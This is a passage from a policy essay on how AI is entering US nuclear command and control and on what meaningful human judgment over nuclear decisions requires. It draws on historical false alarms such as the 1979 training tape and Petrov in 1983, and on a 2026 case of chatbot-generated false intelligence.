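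The most concrete came in November 2024. Cotton imagined a President telling him what he wanted done. As things stood, he would have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how to do it. He would much rather ask for a couple of minutes and come back with options. This would address a real limitation, since planners can now work that fast only on small strikes. During a missile attack, an answer that takes two hours is useless, while one that takes two minutes would use up a third of the six or so minutes that Blair gives the President. (Software would not obviously speed up the legal review.)

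Cotton also wanted AI to go through the terabytes of surveillance data that his staff would otherwise never look at, and to keep track of the condition of his forces. Saltini and colleagues report that the command, in its 2025 posture statement to Congress, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and listed data processing, sharing information with allies, and decision support as uses.

Cotton said that AI must never make the decisions and that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In testimony of March 2025, which Shanahan quotes, he said that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Cotton treated planning as a permitted use. But if software helps to produce the options in two minutes, it also helps to determine what the President can choose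 from.

The use of AI in retargeting is further off, and Saltini and colleagues expect its role there to be secondary. In their sketch, warning sensors would detect a launch, decision-support software would estimate where the missile is going, and targeting software would then reorder the possible targets using intelligence databases and live sensor data. A silo that has just fired is empty, for example, so it might move down the list. An operator could override the ranking. Saltini and colleagues infer much of this from official hints and outside research, and they present it as likely rather than confirmed.

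Older computing methods are more established in nuclear planning than AI. Mineiro pointed out that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has invested heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons. A simulation can calculate blast and fallout from known physics without learning from examples. She wanted AI added to this work for war games and to test plans.

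It is not publicly known what STRATCOM's new tools do or whether any of them contains a language model. The term "decision support" could mean that they only sort reports, or that they rank strike options and recommend one.

### Sending the order

After the President has decided, the order has to reach the forces, possibly through networks that an enemy is jamming, hacking or bombing. Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference in 2025 that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker to the "shooter". The software would route the order based on the state of the network, without changing its content.

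Neuman argued that with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, a human operator "will not have the ability" to find the safest path. Saltini and colleagues agree that the task needs machine speed. At the same event, Neuman insisted on a human in the loop, because an AI is only as good as its data, and said this person should make sure the transmitted data is "exactly right". Neuman's two positions are consistent only if the human checks the message and the machine chooses the route. An operator who cannot work out the safest path can approve the software's choice but has little basis for rejecting it.

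This is an executing action, and a bad route could delay an order or a cancellation. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel, told people not to worry because the President would always decide whether to use the weapon, but Neuman was talking about what happens after that decision.

Neither man proposed using AI to compare authentication codes or turn launch keys. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested more modest uses, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and spotting trends in cyberattacks.

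| Step | In use | In development | Proposed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Automated detection and tracking; some AI, according to Mineiro | Machine learning against false tracks; DIU's request for fusion software | Matching heat signatures; finding faulty sensors | Which learned systems run in live warning |
| Conference and briefing | Automatic alerts to command centres | STRATCOM's decision-support tools | Fuller pictures from combined intelligence | Whether the tools recommend options |
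| Strike planning | Computer models of weapon effects | Unclear | New options in minutes; automatic re-ranking of targets | How current planning software works |
| President's choice | No AI reported | No AI reported | Officials exclude it | Which AI-made material reaches the briefing |
| Sending the order | Communications networks, many of them old | Some AI for cybersecurity | AI that chooses the route | How routing works today |
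| Launch crews | Officers compare codes and turn keys | No AI reported | No AI reported | Details of the launch software |

### Has anything changed since 2025?

In September 2025 Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. At first sight, this conflicts with statements made six months earlier, when STRATCOM called AI central to modernising those systems and Neuman said it "has to be part of" the next generation. Shanahan knew of this ambition, since he quoted Cotton's testimony.

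He may have meant that no government had announced a program to put AI into a particular nuclear command system, or been thinking mainly of machines that decide. Either way, his statement could be consistent with the generals' speeches. It fits less well with Mineiro's claim that AI was already there, unless the two were using different definitions. The evidence that would settle this is classified.

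Saltini and colleagues concluded two months before him that advanced AI was probably already being integrated. Their evidence included OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run missile warning or transmit orders. Anthropic's project was also meant to evaluate the performance and risks of its own model.

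The military doesn't seem to have had clear rules either. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. An engineer can't tell from the 2024 White House prohibition which uses are acceptable.

A year later, there was still little public sign of AI entering nuclear command directly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and his colleague Michael Depp said the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The progress they mentioned was in cybersecurity for NC3. The department was concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and had used it for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. DIU's request was close to nuclear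 warning but not part of it.

The larger change was in the work around the nuclear system. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that by the company's count serves about three million people. In 2025, Shanahan had called indirect integration, through systems next to the nuclear ones, "all but certain". He thought language models outside the nuclear system posed a more immediate risk than most people realised, because their output could shape assessments that later fed into nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution.

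### The indirect route

In the spring of 2026, false intelligence generated by a language model nearly led US troops to board a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters. CNN reported the case on 18 September, and the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai recounts it in *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which apparently combined classified intercepts with material from the internet and misidentified the ship's cargo as nuclear. The US military received intelligence that the ship was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and aircraft took off with armed troops to seize them. Officials looking for further confirmation discovered the error minutes before the operation was to begin.

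The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the basic account to the Pentagon. It also quotes Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, who said that public reports pointed to an ordinary chatbot rather than a tool designed for targeting. Nobody was deciding on nuclear use, and people caught the mistake. But the case shows how an invented claim can get from an analyst's desk to an armed operation. Suppose that the officials had not checked, and that a crisis with China had begun the same week. The claim could then have passed through these hands:

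1. The analyst gives the model some intercepts and web pages, and gets back a paragraph saying that the cargo is nuclear. The analyst knows that a model wrote it and can compare it with the intercepts.
2. The analyst's office issues the paragraph as a report. It now has the command's name on it and looks like any other report. Unless somebody adds a label, the next reader has no way of knowing that a model was involved.
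3. An officer elsewhere, who is compiling a summary on China, reduces the report to one line: China is moving nuclear weapons parts by sea. Any "possibly" in the original may disappear here.
4. Staff at STRATCOM read the summary as background. When a satellite reports a possible launch and analysts ask whether an attack makes sense, the line about the ship makes one seem a little more likely, and a doubtful signal a little more credible.
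5. The officer who briefs the President has a minute or less. He or she might mention the ship in half a sentence, or might just sound more certain.
6. The President hears an experienced officer describe a threat, and decides.

People doing ordinary jobs are in the loop throughout this sequence. The requirement for two independent sensors would not catch the error, because it applies to evidence of a launch, not to written intelligence about what China is doing.

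Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way. The officer at the end sees three documents that agree, all based on one invented event. The ship story could have produced a similar set of matching documents if several offices had used AI to summarise each other's reports.

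Military information was sometimes mislabelled or misread before language models existed. In November 1979, NORAD's headquarters mistakenly sent out a recorded attack scenario. Checks exposed the error in under six minutes, but American air-defence aircraft had already taken off. Human analysts also misread intercepts. Language models mainly add volume and fluency, since they can produce plausible reports faster than anyone can check them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn of a "firehose of information" that could overwhelm decision-makers in a crisis.

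AI can influence a President who never chose to defer to it, because the President may not know that a model wrote part of the intelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders have far too much confidence in their own judgment to defer to an AI on a nuclear launch. That is probably right when the President knows a recommendation comes from an AI, but it doesn't address this indirect influence.

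Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, made this his main point on 11 September, a week before CNN's report. He said the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up decisions, and increasingly acting on people's behalf, rather than from direct authority over the weapons. He argued that newer models worsen automation bias and also bring something "more insidious", which he called "epistemic capture". Judging by the rest of his warning, the term seems to describe people whose whole picture of a situation comes from AI. An officer with automation bias accepts a machine's answer too readily but could still check it against something else. If AI also wrote the summaries and background papers the officer would use for checking, checking carefully might not help.

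In his 2025 article, Shanahan proposed that, at a minimum, anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should have to disclose it. DIU similarly requires its threat software to show its reasoning and where its data came from. Disclosure would have helped at the second step of the ship case, since a reader who knew AI had been used could have asked for the intercepts. But the analyst wasn't working on nuclear options, so a rule limited to nuclear assessments would not have covered the original report. Disclosure would have to begin in ordinary intelligence work and be repeated in every later summary. Even then, as Shanahan acknowledged, there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

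## What makes a judgment more than a formal approval?

Someone who presses a button when told to is, in a sense, in the loop. Campaigners and philosophers concerned about autonomous weapons have tried for more than a decade to define what else human control requires, and most theories of human control come from that debate.

### The button and the light

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2013 governments met in Geneva to consider discussing such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. Article 36, a British campaign group, gave the delegates a memo titled *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). It predicted that no state would defend weapons with no human control at all, so the useful question was what kind of control people should have.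 Having a person in or on the loop did not answer that question, because that person might have "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and known nothing else.

The group wanted "meaningful human control over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits it with coining the term.

The memo's main example was an artillery shell that searches an area for something like the heat of a tank engine and strikes the first match. The commander picks the area and the moment but not the target, so the shell could strike a school bus, which also has a warm engine. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can know roughly what the area contains. A person can have more or less control in this sense, and can exercise some of it beforehand.

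In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) named four elements of control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. The group conceded that "meaningful" was vague, but said any other adjective would be too until governments defined the control they wanted. It also accepted that a user's information may come from many people and machines, as long as it comes together somewhere for somebody to make an informed judgment. In nuclear command, no single person sees everything, so it is not obvious where the information comes together.

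### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have long asked when a person has enough control over an ordinary action to be responsible for it. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that the process that led to the action must be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently, and it must be the person's own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on this theory by extending both requirements to people who act through machines.

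They call their first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. They borrow a definition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the truth if both of these statements hold:

- If there were no children, the method would not report any.
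- If there were children, the method would report them.

Both statements are about what would happen if the facts were different, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well but actually detected snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same test applies to missile warning. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 came from a training tape containing the data a real attack would produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to recognise that the warning was false.

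A system must also track human reasons, so that it would behave differently if the people behind it had reason to want something different. This condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes later work that separates a person's immediate reasons from more distant ones, and points out that a system can follow the immediate reasons perfectly but miss the distant ones. A warning officer's immediate reason might be to report every possible launch on time, and the more distant one to avoid a war started by mistake. Software that reports every hot plume serves the first reason but may defeat the second.

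The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold him or her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, even though everyone means well. Something similar could happen in missile warning if a contractor's engineers knew which tracks their software tended to mislabel, but the officers responsible for the warning did not.

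Neither condition requires the decision to be a good one. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is guilty because he is in control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter view, on which the system must respond to reasons that are actually good, not just to those that move the person. The 2018 version seems better suited to promises about nuclear weapons, because a reckless President can still make a human decision.

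### The American standard

The United States has consistently avoided the word "control" in this debate, preferring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, require such judgment. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the directive's 2023 version and a 2024 submission to the UN in which the United States said the key issue was making sure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

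Keeping a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use presumably requires both judgment and control, and a person can have one without the other. A retired general who follows a crisis on television may judge it very well without controlling anything. An officer who turns a launch key because the codes match has some control over the launch, but hasn't judged whether the strike should happen.

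The word "appropriate" also lets the required level vary with the task. That is sensible for a military that uses automation both to shoot down incoming mortar rounds and to plan bombing raids. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because the government can reply that a low level was appropriate in that case. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general and doesn't depend on context. Russia has complained that "meaningful" is also undefined, which is true, but the word was meant to rule out a person who presses a button when a light comes on, whatever the task. The *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* article says either phrase is better than "in the loop", because both at least raise the question of what the human is supposed to do.

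DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the dispute is smaller than it looks. He asks how a machine could carry out commanders' intentions unless the commanders controlled it, and suspects that American officials have sometimes taken "control" to mean manual control. He believes the Pentagon already practises something close to meaningful human control through testing, training and supervision.

For nuclear command, the directive's scope may matter more than its wording. It covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. At an Army demonstration in 2020, one system gathered targeting data, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched weapons to targets. DiNapoli explains that the directive applied to none of them because none was a weapon. Missile-warning software and STRATCOM's planning tools would presumably fall outside it for the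 same reason.

### When the machine only advises

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) try to fill this gap in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* by extending the concept of meaningful human control to decision-support systems. One of their two cases is nuclear early warning.

Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will leave leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because somebody has to check the machine's answer, which could use up the time saved. They give three reasons for checking. A machine-learning system's accuracy is an average, so nobody can infer from it whether a particular alert is right. Such systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. And it is often impossible to see why they gave a particular answer.

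An invented example shows how serious the first problem could be. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and sensor faults, and mistakes only one in 10,000 for an attack. It will report a false attack about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a hundred each year, and the software never misses one, false reports will still outnumber true ones by ten to one.

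The argument about time is less conclusive. Warning crews already check what their sensors report, so software that finished a minute earlier would give leaders the full extra minute only if checking its answers took no longer than checking does now. It would probably take longer if nobody could see the reasons behind those answers.

Amoroso and colleagues then say that to control an advisory system, people must be able to assess whether its perception is accurate, form a considered judgment about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its output. The human serves as a fail-safe, catching failures the system cannot catch by itself.

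Their other case suggests how this can go wrong. The magazine +972 reported claims by anonymous sources about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. One source said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Sources also described pressure from superiors to approve more targets. If the accounts are accurate, commanders created the shortage of time and could end it by changing their orders. In nuclear warning, the shortage comes from the missile's short flight time, and a state can avoid it only by not depending on launching before impact.

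Amoroso and colleagues propose clearer responsibilities, training that teaches scepticism, and software that deliberately slows people down when they make the most dangerous decisions. The last idea suits target selection better than launch on warning, where the President has no time for added delay.

### What is wrong with "the loop"?

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase "human in the loop". The simplest of his four objections is that nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on the loop if the loop is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. A nuclear launch has the same ambiguity. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an extreme case, in which every step from the satellites to a confident recommendation is automated. A human still makes the final decision, but using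 only information the machine has supplied.

He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human does. He cites three law professors who counted nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors and being a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job. He also complains that the phrase draws attention away from the people who design and test a system, and that it describes humans by their position relative to a machine. The last objection is mostly a matter of taste, but the others apply fully to the American promise on nuclear weapons, which uses the same phrase.

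DiNapoli instead defines human control as generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. Unlike most earlier definitions, this one does not require that somebody be able to intervene in each action. People can exercise control when they design and test a system, operate it, or supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. An automatic gun that shoots down mortar rounds can be under human control even when nobody approves each shot, because engineers decided beforehand what it should fire at and tested it.

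DiNapoli makes this argument for targeting and missile defence, and it applies poorly to nuclear use. Nobody can test a system in a real nuclear war. Supervision works for a swarm of drones because the operator can correct the swarm after its first mistake, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. By DiNapoli's rule, weak testing and supervision mean that the people operating the system at the moment of decision have to do more.

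### Six working conditions

No one of these works gives a full test for a nuclear decision, but taken together they support six conditions.

- *Information independent of the machine.* The person can compare the machine's claim with something the machine did not produce. Article 36 asks only for accurate information, and Amoroso and colleagues for the ability to assess whether the machine is right. The case of the 1979 tape comes closest to requiring independence. Making it a general condition goes further than any of these authors do.
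- *Time.* The person has long enough to use that information. Amoroso and colleagues build their argument on this. DiNapoli also cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who requires time to deliberate before any lethal decision.
- *Competence.* The person knows what the machine does well and where it fails. This is half of the tracing condition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and DiNapoli's "understand" covers it too.
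- *Authority to refuse.* The rules allow the person to say no, and superiors don't punish a reasonable refusal. Amoroso and colleagues support both parts. They note that an operator who overrides a machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the machine.
- *A refusal that changes the outcome.* If the person says no, something different happens. DiNapoli's "shape" implies this, and so does tracking. Separating it from authority is a synthesis, and it matters because a person may be free to object and still have no effect.
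- *Answerability.* The person knows that he or she will have to explain the decision. Article 36, Asaro, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven all require some version of it.

A person needs information, time and competence to make a judgment. They also need authority, and their judgment must affect what happens, for it to give them control. Being answerable gives them a reason to judge carefully. DiNapoli would probably reject this list as a universal standard, since he thinks a definition that requires too much loses its usefulness. But the list is meant only for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible.

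The invented numbers from the warning case show why independence matters. Suppose an officer can consult a second source that never misses a real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, a false report will get past both about once in 10,000 years, and real attacks will outnumber such reports by a hundred to one. If the second source uses the same faulty data, it will repeat the software's mistake, and the odds will still be ten to one that the report is false, though the officer may feel just as reassured.

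### An officer and an alert

Suppose that software labels an event in satellite data as a probable missile launch, with 94% confidence, and holds the alert until an officer approves it. The officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject the alert, using a screen that shows the label, the confidence score and two buttons. The regulations permit rejection, a rejected alert goes no further, and the system records who pressed which button.

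This officer is in the loop, has authority, can change the outcome and is answerable. But the approval is only formal, because the officer has nothing to base it on except the score, and more time would not change that.

Adding the original infrared picture would help an officer who has learned to read one spot a mistake in the software's labelling, but not a fault in the satellite. To detect a satellite fault, the officer would need a second satellite, a radar, or a colleague who knows what the other country is doing. Radar data would come too late for this first alert, so the officer may be able to judge that the alert deserves attention, but not that an attack is under way. An officer who pressed a button labelled "confirm attack" at this stage would be approving a claim that nobody in that position can judge.

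Suppose an officer rejects an alert, but it goes up the chain anyway with a note that the officer disagreed. The note could still matter if someone reads it. But if the next screen shows only the score, the officer has judged the alert without having any control over what happens next.

The officer's record of approvals proves little in any of these versions. Someone who approved all 300 alerts last year may have examined each one and found it sound, or may have stopped checking early in the year. The record doesn't show whether the officer would have rejected a false alert, which is what matters. Commanders could apply the tracking test to the officer by adding unannounced false alerts to exercises.

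### Is legal authority enough?

This may seem to ask too much, because commanders have always relied on staff and instruments that they could not check. No President has ever read raw satellite data, so if judgment required independent checking, it would be hard to say that any President could judge a warning. On the opposing view, a decision is human when the person with legal authority makes it and bears responsibility for it, and that person is free to choose how to use advice from a general or a program.

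Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that autonomous weapons stay under control if commanders follow NATO's official targeting procedures. Roorda argued that commanders who follow them will use a weapon only where it does what they intend, and that those who ignore them are clearly to blame. DiNapoli wants more than formal authority, but he gives two analogies that also help the case that it is enough. A soldier can fire a mortar without understanding Newton's physics, and a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument.

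This is partly right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance and through other people, and that legal roles help to make someone responsible. In their example, a pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to have checked the aircraft. A President can rely on a warning crew in the same way. The six conditions would be unreasonable if they required a leader to check everything personally.

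A procedure cannot give people abilities they lack. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general can be required to assess all this, and can sign a form stating that the assessment was done, without being able to do it.

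People can also be held responsible for events they had little control over. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. DiNapoli recounts that federal investigators found the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, and the captain's legal responsibility, though never in doubt, did not help them work it out.

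The analogies also depend on conditions that nuclear warning lacks. Engineers understand the mortar, soldiers have fired it many thousands of times, and the crew can see where a round lands and adjust. The conductor hears a wrong note immediately. A leader who receives a false warning of a nuclear attack may learn that it was false only when no warheads arrive, which is too late if the leader has already launched missiles in response.

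Human staff are a harder comparison because they can be as opaque and as wrong as any program. But a President can ask a general what else a signal might be, and two advisers with different backgrounds are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. These advantages disappear if all the advisers are reading the same program's output.

A President who tossed a coin to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would not have judged whether to launch, even if the order was lawful in form. The President would still be fully responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result and cannot blame the coin. Under the opposing view, a human would have made the decision, but it is hard to believe that any government promising human control meant to allow a launch decided this way.

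Deciding to toss the coin was a judgment about how to choose, not about whether an attack was under way or what to do about it. Trusting a well-tested program is much more reasonable than trusting a coin, because there can be good evidence that the program is usually right. But somebody still has to be able to find out whether it is right this time and tell the President before the order goes out.

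## Does a person who passes on an algorithm's recommendation exercise judgment?

Suppose a program recommends a nuclear strike, and an officer reads the recommendation to the President. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, asked whether the Pentagon would accept that, or whether the officer would first have to understand the data and form their own judgment. The American promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't answer the question, since both cases satisfy it.

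Much depends on what the officer does with the recommendation. There are four possibilities:

- *Transmitting* means repeating the machine's result unchanged.
- *Translating* means putting the result into words the next person can use, for example by turning a score of 94% into "high confidence".
- *Endorsing after checking* means comparing the result with other evidence and telling the next person that it holds up.
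- *Withholding* means declining to pass the result on as true. The officer may say nothing, or may report that the machine seems to be wrong.

An officer who only passes on an algorithm's recommendation has not judged whether an attack is under way. That may be fine, because someone has to relay messages accurately, but it becomes a problem if the recipient thinks the officer has checked the recommendation.

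Paraphrasing an algorithm's output takes some judgment, but mostly about wording. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm trained to spot signs that a missile is being fuelled. Its display could read "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detected, and might lead an analyst to look for more information. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion about the other country's intentions, which the algorithm has not assessed. An officer who paraphrases "fueling" as "preparing to launch" passes on a claim that neither the officer nor the algorithm has tested.

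A person can endorse a recommendation only if they have something to check it against. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional warning operator, Technical Sergeant Jack Nichols, who used to compare each alarm with his sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning tools have cut him off from the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and report it. Although he is still supposed to evaluate alarms, all he can really do is pass them on.

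Withholding an alert gives the officer the most power, because superiors may never hear of it. An officer may withhold one after careful judgment or with no judgment at all, for example by ignoring every alarm out of habit.

### Greenland and Colorado

On 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, with 99.9% certainty, that Soviet missiles were on their way. The station's new early-warning system had picked up its own signals bouncing off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The station corrected the warning before NORAD told the President. The political scientist Nathan Orlando gives this account in an article in the journal *Survival*, which the Russian-language outlet RTVI quotes in *Американский Think Tank*.

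Orlando's account leaves out how the station found the mistake and what NORAD's officers said to each other in the meantime, so it is weak evidence of their judgment. It is more useful as evidence about the 99.9% figure, which presumably measured how closely the echoes resembled the ones the program expected from missiles. The figure could not have been the chance of a Soviet attack, because nobody had prepared the program for echoes from the Moon. An officer who accurately repeated it to the President would still have badly misled him.

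The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began when a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders then decided against retaliation. Some people had passed on the computer's warning and acted on it, while others checked it against the satellite data, which the tape had not affected.

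One of the people passing it along was William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were in the air. (Gates was retelling what Brzezinski remembered, and some of it may belong to a false alarm in June 1980, which also came in the early morning.)

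The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false alarm that Odom received. The Pentagon's war room called to tell him that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He had to decide whom to wake, and he presumably had no sensor of his own to consult.

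Two incidents in 1980 show how much can depend on what people know from outside the system. On 5 March, staff were testing a new radar site. According to a memo by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events* (1980), two simulations went well, but in another the system took a simulated target for a real one. The memo dismissed the result because the site was not yet operational, and a NORAD general had been there for the test. The mistake resembled the one with the training tape, but this time people knew a simulation was running.

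The false data appeared twice in June 1980. On June 3, it led officers to convene a missile threat conference. On the afternoon of June 6, the computers at NORAD and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, produced almost the same information. According to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm did not reach the level of a conference this time. Some crews still started their engines, but the President's airborne command post did not move.

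Anyone who remembered the false alarm on the 3rd had a good reason to doubt the computers on the 6th. But that reason would have been just as persuasive if the second warning had been real and happened to look like the first.

After these alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Jimmy Carter. According to Time's summary of the memo, Brown expected the automated parts of the warning system to produce misleading indications from time to time, but saw no chance that anybody would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes him as counting on "human safeguards". But Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

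### What did Petrov report?

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. According to the blog post *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (Matey-Coste, 2026), the system gave the report its highest reliability rating. But it had mistaken sunlight reflected by clouds for missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was probably false.

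Petrov had several reasons. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. He also knew the system was new and relatively untested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Depp and Scharre add that the early-warning radars had not picked up any missiles.

Accounts differ on what he did next. Orlando writes that he did nothing, and Falcone and colleagues say he deliberately failed to act. Chatham House says he did not report an incoming attack. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* says he refused to report the alert as a confirmed strike. Depp and Scharre say he reported a malfunction.

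Petrov most likely did report a malfunction. Chatham House and Arab News mention only what he did not tell his superiors, so their accounts are compatible with his having reported one. It is also hard to imagine that the duty officer at a warning centre could keep quiet while the alarm was sounding. The best evidence that he stayed silent is his remark to the BBC thirty years later, quoted by Arab News, that nobody would have objected "if I had sent my report up the chain of command". But he had just been talking about the data that pointed to an attack, so "my report" probably meant a report that missiles were coming.

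If Petrov had stayed silent, he would have taken the decision away from his superiors, who would not have known there was anything to decide. By reporting a malfunction, he told them about the alert and that he thought it was false, and they could have overruled him. His report is the clearest example of judgment in any of these cases, and it was apparently not what his job required. Chatham House says he received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

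Petrov had weaker evidence of a false alarm than the fame of his story suggests. If Soviet radars resembled American ones, which detect an ICBM about ten minutes into its flight, the fact that they showed nothing in the first few minutes meant very little. The warning system was new, which was a reason to distrust any alert, true or false. The small number of missiles was better evidence, because a faulty sensor can easily show five launches, while a country trying to destroy the Soviet arsenal would be very unlikely to start with five.

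The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, argues that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported a strike. Petrov thought so too, and said his superiors were lucky he had been on duty.

These incidents don't quite show that humans can tell a false alarm from a real attack, although people often cite them as proof. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an officer who dismissed every alert since 1960 would have been right every time. Petrov was right to dismiss a false alarm, but nobody knows what he would have done if the attack had been real.

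### What is an endorsement worth?

Comparing how often a person endorses real alerts with how often he or she endorses false ones helps show what a human adds. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that an alert is real are 1 to 1,000, so that out of 100,100 alerts, 100 are real and 100,000 are false. Officer A checks carefully and endorses 99% of real alerts and 1% of false ones. Officer B approves almost everything and endorses 99% of both.

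| | Real alerts endorsed | False alerts endorsed | Chance that an endorsed alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 99 | 1,000 | 99 in 1,099, about 9% |
| Officer B | 99 | 99,000 | 99 in 99,099, about 0.1% |

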